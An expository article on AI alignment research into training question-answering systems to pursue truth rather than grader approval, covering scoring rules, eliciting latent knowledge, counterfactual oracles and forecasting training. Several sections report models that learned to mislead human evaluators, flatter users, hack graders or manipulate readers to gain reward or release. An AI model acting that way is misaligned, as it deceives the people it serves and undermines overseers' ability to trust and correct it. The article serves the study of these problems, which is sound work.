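# Training question-answering AI to aim at truth rather than approval

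## What a score for right answers can refer to

Companies build question-answering AI systems by training a language model to predict how a text continues, then training it again to answer questions. The second stage usually rewards answers that score well, which makes such answers more frequent. Developers want to reward true answers, but a training program has no direct access to the truth. It uses a stand-in, such as a person's verdict, a stored label or a score that software computes, and a model can satisfy the stand-in while answering falsely. AI safety researchers have therefore proposed several ways to tie the reward more closely to truth. Some are for forecasts, some are for questions too hard for people to check, and one is for predictions that come true because people read them and act on them.

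In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model being trained, here called the *answerer*, produces several different answers to a question. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each answer a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the answerer's numerical settings to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats with another question. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers often collect a limited set of human verdicts, typically on which of two answers is better, and train a second model to predict them. This *reward model* then does the grading. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

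The model being trained receives only a score, without the reason for it. If people write the labels, the model may learn to imitate their mistakes, and if people rate the answers, it may learn to produce false claims that they rate highly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe both risks and expect them to grow as models take on work that people can no longer check reliably.

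### Truth, record and score

"Aim for accuracy" can refer to three different targets. Suppose an AI is asked whether a ministry published its flood report on time. The ministry did, so the true answer is "yes". But the developers copied their stored label from an outdated web page that still lists the report as late, so the *record* (the label or outcome against which the grader compares answers) is "no". The grading software also has a fault that gives full marks to any blank answer.

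An answerer that aims at the truth replies "yes" and gets no marks. One that aims at the record replies "no", which is false, and gets full marks. One that aims at the computed score may leave the answer blank, since a blank earns full marks even when it cannot guess the record. If the web page had been up to date and the software had worked correctly during training, all three answerers would have given the same replies and received the same marks, so nobody could have used the marks to tell them apart.

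This raises two questions about any training scheme. The first is whether a false answer can score well in training, which one can check by looking for cases where the grader or the record departs from the facts. The second is which of truth, record and score the trained model pursues when they differ, if all three agreed during training. Inspecting the grader cannot settle the second question, because the answer depends on what the model learned. Experimenters have begun to measure one part of it in real models, called reward-seeking, which is behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

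### Proper scoring rules and a faulty record

Many questions have no certain answer, so it is better to answer them with a probability. A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if stating one's actual belief gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse one.

Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let q be the stated probability. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, gives 1 − (q − y)². The logarithmic rule gives ln q if the event happened and ln(1 − q) if it did not. An answerer whose actual belief is p expects this from the quadratic rule:

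p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated q, and it is zero when q equals p. If the belief p is 0.7, stating 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, stating 0.9 scores 0.75, and claiming certainty scores 0.70. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which also peaks at q = p. For the same belief, stating 0.7 scores about −0.61 on average and stating 0.9 about −0.76, while claiming certainty risks an unlimited loss.

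Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the score is 1 minus the distance between q and y, someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to score 0.58 by stating 0.7 and 0.70 by stating 1, so training on that rule would teach overconfidence.

The guarantee has a gap, though. The y in these formulas is whatever the grader has on file. Suppose the record marks true events as false at rate a, and false events as true at rate b. An answerer with belief p should then expect the record to come out "true" with probability

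r = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and r is the report that earns the best expected score. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a belief of 0.7 becomes 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. An answerer that is sure of an event should say 0.90, and one that is sure of its absence should say 0.05. The rule is still proper, but toward the record. It rewards a good forecast of the label, and this coincides with a good forecast of the event only where the labels are right.

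Errors of this kind are repairable when someone knows the two rates. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, constructed scores that use the noisy record and yet, on average, equal the score the same report would have earned against the truth. Write S₁ for the score a report would earn if the event were true and S₀ for the score if it were false. The corrected score is

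- [(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀] / (1 − a − b) when the record is "true";
- [(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁] / (1 − a − b) when the record is "false".

The unwanted terms cancel when the score is averaged over the record's errors, so 0.7 is again the best report for a belief of 0.7. The method fails only when a + b = 1, because the record is then equally likely to show the event whether or not it happened, and so carries no information about it.

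All of this assumes that a and b stay the same whatever the answerer replies, as they do for a clerk's typing errors. Other errors depend on the answer: a persuasive argument can lead a grader to accept a false claim, and a published forecast can change the event it describes. Errors of this kind can reward distortion much more. In the example above, shading the report from 0.7 to 0.645 improves the expected quadratic score by only 0.003. But if the answer's wording leads the record keeper to enter "true" 95 times in 100, whatever happened, the best expected score against that record rises from 0.77 to 0.95. That gain is about sixty times as large, and none of it comes from better knowledge of the event. A fixed correction for a and b doesn't help here, because the answer changes those rates. One remedy is to hide some answers from every reader and score only those. This step is called erasure,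 and the counterfactual oracle design relies on it.

### Reporting what one knows, or what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI can cause people to misjudge its plans. The AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge each plan by the camera footage the AI predicts it will produce. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the footage looks equally good. Since the AI selects plans that people rate highly, it may well select one that only makes the diamond look safe.

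The AI must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and his co-authors therefore proposed adding a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

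Two kinds of reporter are consistent with such training. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. On the simple cases, both give the same answers and get the same scores. When the plan involves an undetectable fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. The human simulator is aiming at the record, as described above, and the record here is a person's verdict.

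Even with perfect labels, the direct translator only ties with the human simulator. If a person mislabels a single training case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores higher. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would still find the direct translator, because the AI already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they could find no argument that this must happen.

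Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish truthfulness, giving the true answer, from honesty, giving the answer the model considers most probable. They also generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which predicts the verdict of any grader, human or not. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it. These predictions differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

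They prove two results. The first is that if the grader makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable answerer is an evaluation simulator. "Sufficiently capable" means that the answerer responds in the best possible way under any change of circumstances, which no existing model does. The second is that if the grader is perfect in training but would err somewhere outside it, training that doesn't favor one equally capable answerer over another may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest answerer. This result shows that the outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Actual training algorithms may well favor one or the other, and which one they favor matters a great deal. Still, the result shows that a training scheme can rule out every false answer during training without determining what the model aims at.

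### Approval and correctness in experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval pulls approval away from correctness. They distinguished three rewards that match the three objects fairly closely: correctness, the rating of a human evaluator with limited time, and the automatic proxy that training actually used. Their measure of correctness was a record, though a careful one. For questions about long stories, it came from several readers without a time limit, and for programs, it came from about 34 software tests each. They trained small models against the proxy, then asked 35 people to judge answers about the stories within three minutes each and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes each.

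| Task and proxy used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

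Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator had time to write. When the team rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

These results need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The answerer saw only the opening, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough to determine the answer. The researchers reran one of the three set-ups, the one with general preferences, using the full text, a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during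 training. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. So the missing text does not explain the whole difference, but they did not test the newer model and the new prompt separately. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

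The part of the 2024 result that still holds is narrower than the paper's title. Approval rose but correctness did not when the answerer mostly could not find the right answer and the grader could not have recognised it. Those conditions are a poor model of ordinary training, where developers try to give both the answerer and the grader the information they need. They are closer to the case that worries safety researchers, where no available grader can check the answer.

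*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop in which an assistant could see product details that the customer could not. After the assistant was trained for immediate customer satisfaction, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating. But when the assistant could see that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, or had it in an undesirable form, the share of replies claiming it had the desired feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the information was missing, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

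Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options. These estimates changed much less than its claims to customers. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it. The evidence comes from small Llama models, and multiple-choice answers are also model outputs, so they are only indirect evidence of any belief. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model had the right information but reported something more welcome.

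How common is the underlying fault in the graders themselves? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took prompts in which a user voices a false belief. For each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Their theory predicts the effect of training on such a grader. If s is the share of answers that agree before training, and β is the strength of a weak push toward higher reward, the share changes by approximately

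β × s(1 − s) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

A model that almost never agrees with the error therefore hardly changes, because s(1 − s) is close to zero. In a test, the researchers had a model produce several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the user's error rose on the prompts where the grader favoured agreement and fell on the others.

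A general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation for this, because who judges the answers, and under what instructions, seems to matter a good deal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Across three collections of human preferences, the margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

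Automated graders can have the same fault. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against graders whose written criteria stressed values chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than it did when trained with criteria that played down the same values. When the values were picked at random, stressing them sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

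## The counterfactual oracle: scored only when nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system designed for cases where a forecast can influence the event it describes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors abandon the company because of the prediction, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets a perfect score for accuracy. Researchers call this a *self-confirming prediction*.

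Let f(p) be the expected outcome once people have read the prediction p. A prediction is self-confirming if f(p) = p, which makes it a *fixed point* of f. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that these predictions are the equilibria of a two-player game. One player picks p to score well against a target q, the other picks q to score well against the outcome f(p), and at a fixed point neither player can improve their score by changing only their own choice. A question may have several fixed points, and all of them are accurate once announced.

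An answerer scored after people have read its answer may do better still by being wrong. Suppose an event has probability 0.1 + 0.8p once people have read the forecast p. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces, and it scores 0.75 on average under the quadratic rule. A forecast of 1 is wrong, because it raises the event's probability only to 0.9, but it scores 0.9 on average. Although the quadratic rule is proper, the answerer gains by making the event more predictable.

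In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and then it could collect the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give that answer.

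### The design step by step

1. People ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers with a number o, which stays hidden for the moment.
3. A random draw decides whether an *erasure* takes place. The chance is small, and the oracle cannot influence or predict the result.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system waits for the real value of F, compares it with o and gives the oracle the score S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.
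5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read o.

Write E for the erasure, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is then I_E · S(F, o). Let m stand for E(F|E), the expected value of F given an erasure. Under the quadratic rule S(F, o) = −(F − o)², the oracle's expected reward is

−P(E) × [Var(F|E) + (m − o)²]

The chance of erasure, P(E), does not depend on the answer. Neither do the variance and m, because nobody reads an erased answer, so it cannot affect F. The oracle can improve only the last term, which is zero when o = m. Its best answer is therefore E(F|E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a more general family of rules, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) for any strictly convex function g, and these have the same best answer.

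The word *counterfactual* refers to the situation in which nobody reads the answer, which usually does not happen. The oracle cannot increase its reward by manipulating readers, because the reward is zero whenever people read the answer, whatever they do next, and depends on the answer only when nobody reads it.

The oracle can also answer several questions in one episode, with the scores added together. It can name the most likely outcome of an event and give its probability. For this, Armstrong and O'Rourke choose a rule whose expected score rises with the probability of the named outcome. With g(o) = o², for instance, an oracle that reports probabilities honestly earns 0.36 on average for naming an outcome of probability 0.6, and 0.09 for naming one of probability 0.3.

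### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The network had to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company i earns 26 − i. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast.

For a company with an unread profit of 6, the profit after reading is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast:

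| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Error after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

If a network learned from published forecasts, its forecasts would move from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and so on, towards the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns only from erased forecasts, for which the right answer is always 6.

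In the experiment, the squared error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on those people read, because the network was still predicting what profits would have been without readers. The formula implies a lasting error of 30% of the unread profit, which is 1.8 for this company and 7.5 for the most profitable one. If all the companies come up equally often, the average squared error is about 19.

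So the scheme prevents an answer from scoring well if it is false about a world where nobody reads it. But 6 is wrong as a forecast of what will actually happen once people read it. Someone who knew exactly how readers react could convert 6 to 7.8, but nobody has that formula outside a toy example.

Armstrong later compared four simplified oracles on another toy problem. Each oracle outputs a number between −5 and 5, which shifts the outcome. The answers −2 and 4 are self-confirming. Answers in a narrow band around 2.5 represent hacking the set-up and get a perfect score.

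- An oracle that ignored its own influence and averaged past outcomes ended at 4 in 69% of 1,000 runs, although outcomes there varied so much that its predictions were poor. In the other runs it got stuck at −5.
- An oracle that tried 101 possible answers and kept the best one found the hack.
- The same method with only the 11 whole numbers missed the hack and settled on −2 or −3.
- A counterfactual oracle, with erasure on a tenth of the turns, settled on 1, the average outcome after an erasure. The hack was worth nothing to it.

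The oracle with 11 answers is an example of the other design in the 2017 paper, the *low-bandwidth oracle*. People always read what it says, but it can choose only from a short list of answers they believe to be safe. It may still pick a self-confirming answer from the list.

### Conditions and cost

The argument for the counterfactual oracle rests on four conditions:

- **The oracle cannot manipulate the automatic judge.** If an answer can corrupt the software that scores it, the oracle can earn a high reward without predicting F.
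- **The oracle cares only about the current episode.** Otherwise it could give up nothing today, since a read answer earns zero anyway, and use that answer to make later questions easier.
- **Nobody puts the same question to a second oracle after an erasure.** The first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. In symbols, it would report E(F|E₁) when people want E(F|E₁, E₂), the value with both answers erased.
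- **People follow through after an erasure.** If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment even when they never see the answer. Otherwise there is no result to score, and the answers that people do read lose their value as well.

Erasure also makes training data scarce. With a 1% chance of erasure, 10,000 questions yield 100 scored answers, which users never see. A question about the share price in three months takes three months to score. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes say the main practical drawback is the expense and delay, along with the loss of what the oracle could have learned from the answers that weren't erased.

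A hundred scored answers can also miss rare faults. If the oracle makes a certain kind of mistake in 1% of its answers, there is about a 37% chance that none of the scored answers contains it. Raising the erasure rate helps because more answers are scored, but people then receive fewer of the answers they asked for.

One way to lose fewer answers is to model the erasure instead of carrying it out. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), the oracle uses a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, and picks the answer that would best predict that world. But if no answers are actually erased, the oracle has no direct record of what people do when they see a blank screen. Holtman treats the random erasures of the original design as experiments that provide that record. He also suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated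 question, since it told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. That means erasing fewer answers, but it depends on judging correctly which questions are unrelated.

### Random selection as a guarantee

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano explains why the random draw is useful even where no forecast can influence anything. Developers normally collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then release it. The examples go out of date, and they may contain accidental patterns that do not hold once the system is in use.

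Under *counterfactual oversight*, the system continues to learn after its release. After it handles each case, a random draw decides whether someone will label that case for training. As long as the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot behave well only on the training cases, so good behaviour on the labelled cases is evidence of good behaviour on the others. Christiano thinks this is more than most applications need. He wanted to know whether very powerful systems could be trained by a method that is almost completely reliable and needs few extra resources, and he concluded that such a method exists.

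The guarantee covers what the system produces, but not what happens once people see it. In the company experiment, the network gave the same forecasts whether or not an erasure followed, as Christiano's argument requires. The forecasts were accurate when nobody read them, but inaccurate when people did, because the readers changed the profits.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, which trains a model to match given labels. The learning is *online*, meaning that it continues while the model is in use. In this reading, "erasure" means that the current episode was randomly selected for training. People may look at the question when they prepare the label, but nobody may see the answer until simple software has measured its distance from the label.

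This makes the design look less exotic, but it also shows how many problems remain. Dai thinks the original paper's claim that the design is "both safe and useful" is wrong or misleading. The oracle might perform badly, even harmfully, while it adjusts to a change in the world. It might predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its labels, and give answers that serve that future controller. If it can only approximate human behaviour, the result might resemble a person with non-human values. And training might produce a model that pursues something other than low error on the current question.

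### What the causal diagrams establish

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses the oracle with diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. It proves that a system can have an incentive to influence part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the system's reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, a chain runs from the answer to the state of the world and then to the reward, so the system has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so.

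The counterfactual oracle breaks this chain in one of two places, depending on the draw. If people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads from the world to the reward. If the machine scores the answer, nobody reads it, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answer. The other paper by Everitt and his co-authors diagrams the same result as two worlds side by side, an actual one in which people read the answer and an imagined one in which they do not, with the reward attached only to the imagined one.

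The proof assumes that the system is perfectly rational and reasons about causes, and that the designer's diagram includes every arrow. Everitt and colleagues mention a *Super Mario* game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which its designers never intended. A similar flaw in the scoring software would add an arrow directly from the answer to the reward, and erasure would not remove it.

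### Answers about a world nobody lives in

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who consult an oracle know from the start that they will read its answer. Once they do, the assumption that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes what would have happened if nobody had read it, rather than what will happen.

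Armstrong had already conceded much of this in 2019. In *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle, he warned that a counterfactual answer might not mean anything real to its readers. He responded by looking for questions whose counterfactual answers are useful anyway.

In one of his examples, a donor is choosing among a million research projects. The donor promises that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle to predict which team would beat the others most consistently. This question still makes sense if nobody reads the answer, and the donor can use the answer if it isn't erased. But a random pair from a million would almost never include the recommended team, so training an oracle this way would require a much shorter list.

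*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai won the $350 prize for suggestions of this kind. One entry asked the oracle to predict the most popular posts on a research forum over a coming period. If the prediction was erased unread, software would compare it with the real posts. This suits the counterfactual oracle because readers want the posts that researchers would have written without its help. The scheme could fail if a cleverly written text fooled the comparison software, or if a harmful AI wrote some of the posts that appeared after the erasure.

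Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested that when the oracle's answer is erased, a person could answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions. The oracle would then be scored on how closely it had predicted that person's answer. He added that this would not guarantee anything about what the trained model would aim at.

A contestant known as cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw in the whole approach. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the message they would send back from a week in the future. If they also consult oracles during that week, the message may contain information from the week after, and so on. A harmful AI that arises years later could pass text back along this chain to the present. The discussion under *Contest* produced a remedy in which people stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hits an oracle that looks N days ahead. This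 limits the chain to one link, though a harmful AI that arises within those N days could still get a message through.

### Several oracles at once

The ban on a second oracle is hard to enforce when different organisations build their own oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer stays hidden but that people will read the other oracle's answer.

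For the company with an unread profit of 6, this can almost completely defeat the design. Suppose the two oracles forecast a and b, with separate erasure draws, and readers respond to whichever forecast they can see. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, people still read b and the company earns 4.2 + 0.6b, so the first oracle learns to forecast about that amount. The second likewise learns to forecast about 4.2 + 0.6a. If both erasure rates are 1%, the two forecasts settle at about 10.4, almost exactly the self-confirming value of 10.5, even though each oracle follows the design correctly.

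A commenter on Dai's post suggested, as a possible solution, that the organisations share one random draw. The forecasts then disappear together, and both oracles learn to answer 6. But competing companies would have to agree on the draw, which questions count as the same, and what to do after an erasure.

A single oracle can have the same problem. After an erasure, people who still want an answer may rephrase the question and ask again, and the new answer then affects the outcome used to score the erased one. Rubi and Johannes consider a stricter version in which the oracle predicts a world where no oracle exists or could exist. This would remove the influence of other oracles, but nobody knows how to train it, since no random draw can create such a world and let us observe what happens there. It would also make the answers less relevant to a world full of AI systems.

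### True error and computed error

Even with one oracle and a perfect draw, it is still unclear what the trained model aims at. In a comment on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the error, and that a sufficiently capable oracle might affect that machine. Making the machine hard to hack would still leave a system looking for ways to hack it. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the answer is stored in memory and simple software compares it with an independent label.

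Christiano argued instead that *gradient descent*, the usual way of training a model in small steps that reduce its error, would not optimise the model for hacking the grader. The worry is about which goal the model happens to acquire, a problem researchers call *inner alignment*.

Dai then explained that one model might try to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, while another might try to minimise the number that the machine computes. The second would hack the machine if it could. But the two behave alike in every training episode without a hack, like the answerers in the flood-report example that aimed at the record and at the score.

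Dai soon noticed that even aiming at the record is not enough, because a model that optimises for a match between its answer and the label could try to change the label. The design needs a model that minimises the true distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even if it does. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would easily produce one.

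A related disagreement concerned *myopia*, which here means caring only about the current episode. Dai argued that gradient descent should favour it, because any effort spent on future episodes makes the current answer slightly worse. Hubinger was less confident, because he thought a simple goal might well extend beyond the training program's episode boundaries, especially in the real world, where one episode can affect the next. Christiano pointed out that most commonly used algorithms are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly.

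Christiano and Hubinger can both be right, because Christiano's point is about what the algorithm rewards and Hubinger's is about what goals a model may develop under it. A training method can give no credit for long-term plans and still produce a model that has them, if those plans do not hurt its performance in training. None of the three offered an experiment to measure how often this happens. The company experiment cannot measure it either, because a network of that size has no plans to examine.

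### Answers that remain true after people read them

In June 2026, Heitzig proposed a different approach for answers that people will read. He accepts that these answers will influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn. He is concerned with the choice between several self-confirming answers.

He gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will see the answer too. An answer of 0.1 comes true because it discourages everyone. A confident 0.9 also comes true, as does 0.8, though only precariously. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is helping to decide the founder's future, and it could learn to pick whichever suits it.

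Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values, constructed by a fixed rule. The rule starts from the *baseline*, the outcome to expect if the oracle declines to answer. It adds the outcome that would follow from announcing the baseline, then the outcomes that would follow from announcing any selection of the values collected so far, and continues until the set stops growing, with limits included. Let f(C) now be the outcome expected after people read the set C. In its basic form, the answer is the smallest set for which

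C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The set contains exactly the outcomes that can occur when readers adopt all or part of it. This set is the *least fixed point*, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered sets, guarantees that it exists. If the answer has no effect on events, the set contains only the ordinary single prediction.

The rule becomes simpler if the oracle may report only intervals and three assumptions hold: a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, and any outcome of announcing a range could also result from announcing a single value within it. The interval then runs from the baseline, which is the counterfactual oracle's answer, to the self-confirming value that people would reach by announcing the baseline, then the resulting outcome, and so on. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the interval is 6 to 10.5. After people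 read it, the actual profit lies between 7.8 and 10.5, so the interval is still correct.

The answer is less precise, and it can depend heavily on the baseline. In Heitzig's numerical version of the startup example, the baseline is 0.4. The least fixed point consists of the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out both 0.8 and 0.9, because repeated announcements that start at 0.4 drift down to 0.1. A variant that must include every self-confirming value gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90, which treats them all alike but gives the founder very little information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

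He proposes adding the method to the Scientist AI programme, which trains its predictor without any signal that depends on the consequences of its answers. A network would predict how people react to each possible announcement, and a separate search would apply the rule, so training never rewards the network for the choice of answer. This removes the oracle's discretion, but it requires reliable predictions about announcements nobody has made. Only the answer people actually receive leads to an outcome that can correct the network. Random erasures could provide evidence about the baseline, but not about how the founder would have reacted to a forecast of 0.9 that she never saw. If the network misjudges that reaction, the set may be wrong even if the search follows the rule exactly.

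## Forecasts scored after the event: Foresight Learning

A counterfactual oracle can learn from an erased forecast only after the outcome is known. Foresight Learning, a method from the company Lightning Rod Labs, avoids this wait by training on past events and hiding their outcomes from the answerer. The forecasts cannot influence events that have already happened. Each training question therefore resembles one whose answer was erased, without depriving any user of an answer.

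Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the procedure:

1. Software freezes a collection of English-language news at some past date, leaving out articles with a missing or unclear publication date.
2. Using only the frozen news, it writes a yes-or-no question about an event due after that date.
3. A *resolver*, here the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened. It never sees a forecast.
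4. The answerer reads the question and the frozen news, reasons in writing and states a probability. It does this four times, and chance variation in the generated text makes the four attempts differ.
5. Each attempt earns the logarithmic score, with the resolver's verdict as the outcome.
6. The training algorithm compares the four scores and adjusts the model accordingly.

The last step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the reasoning, and a negative advantage lowers it.

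### Why one outcome favours boldness

Suppose the four attempts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the event happens. The average score is −0.69.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.59 | −1.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.33 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.00 | +0.41 | +0.12 |
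| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.92 | +0.88 | −0.38 |

Training on this event reinforces the forecast of 0.9 most and 0.7 less, leaves 0.5 almost unchanged, and discourages 0.2. A forecast of 0.99 would have scored even higher. If the evidence supported 0.7, the honest forecast scores lower than a more confident one.

Over many events with similar evidence, however, a forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage, as the last column shows. About three in ten of these events do not happen, and a forecast of 0.9 loses about twice as much on each of those as it gains on each one that does happen. Honest forecasts score best only if the model has to treat these events alike. If it learns to recognise individual training questions, it can score better by predicting the recorded outcome of each one.

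Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes over the same data. They contrast this with mathematics, where a memorised answer is still correct when the same problem comes up again. A model that has memorised "heads" for a coin toss gives the wrong probability of heads. Stopping training early reduces the drift.

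Another remedy is to use prediction-market prices as labels. A price of 70% gives the model more information about an uncertain event than a bare "yes" does. For events with a 70% chance, the average of N independent outcomes typically misses the true chance by about 0.46/√N. If market prices for such events are consistently off by 0.10, outcomes become a better guide than prices once there are more than about 21 comparable events. But training only on prices gives a model no incentive to become more accurate than the market. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest combining prices with outcomes. They cite earlier work that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome.

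### A proper score can survive or fail in the update

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed that this division makes models overconfident about chance events. Turtel and colleagues leave out this division.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what the division does to the target. Let q be the true chance of "yes", and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the spreads of the model's scores when the outcome is "yes" and "no". With large groups, and ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update pushes the model towards

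(q/σ₁) / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀]

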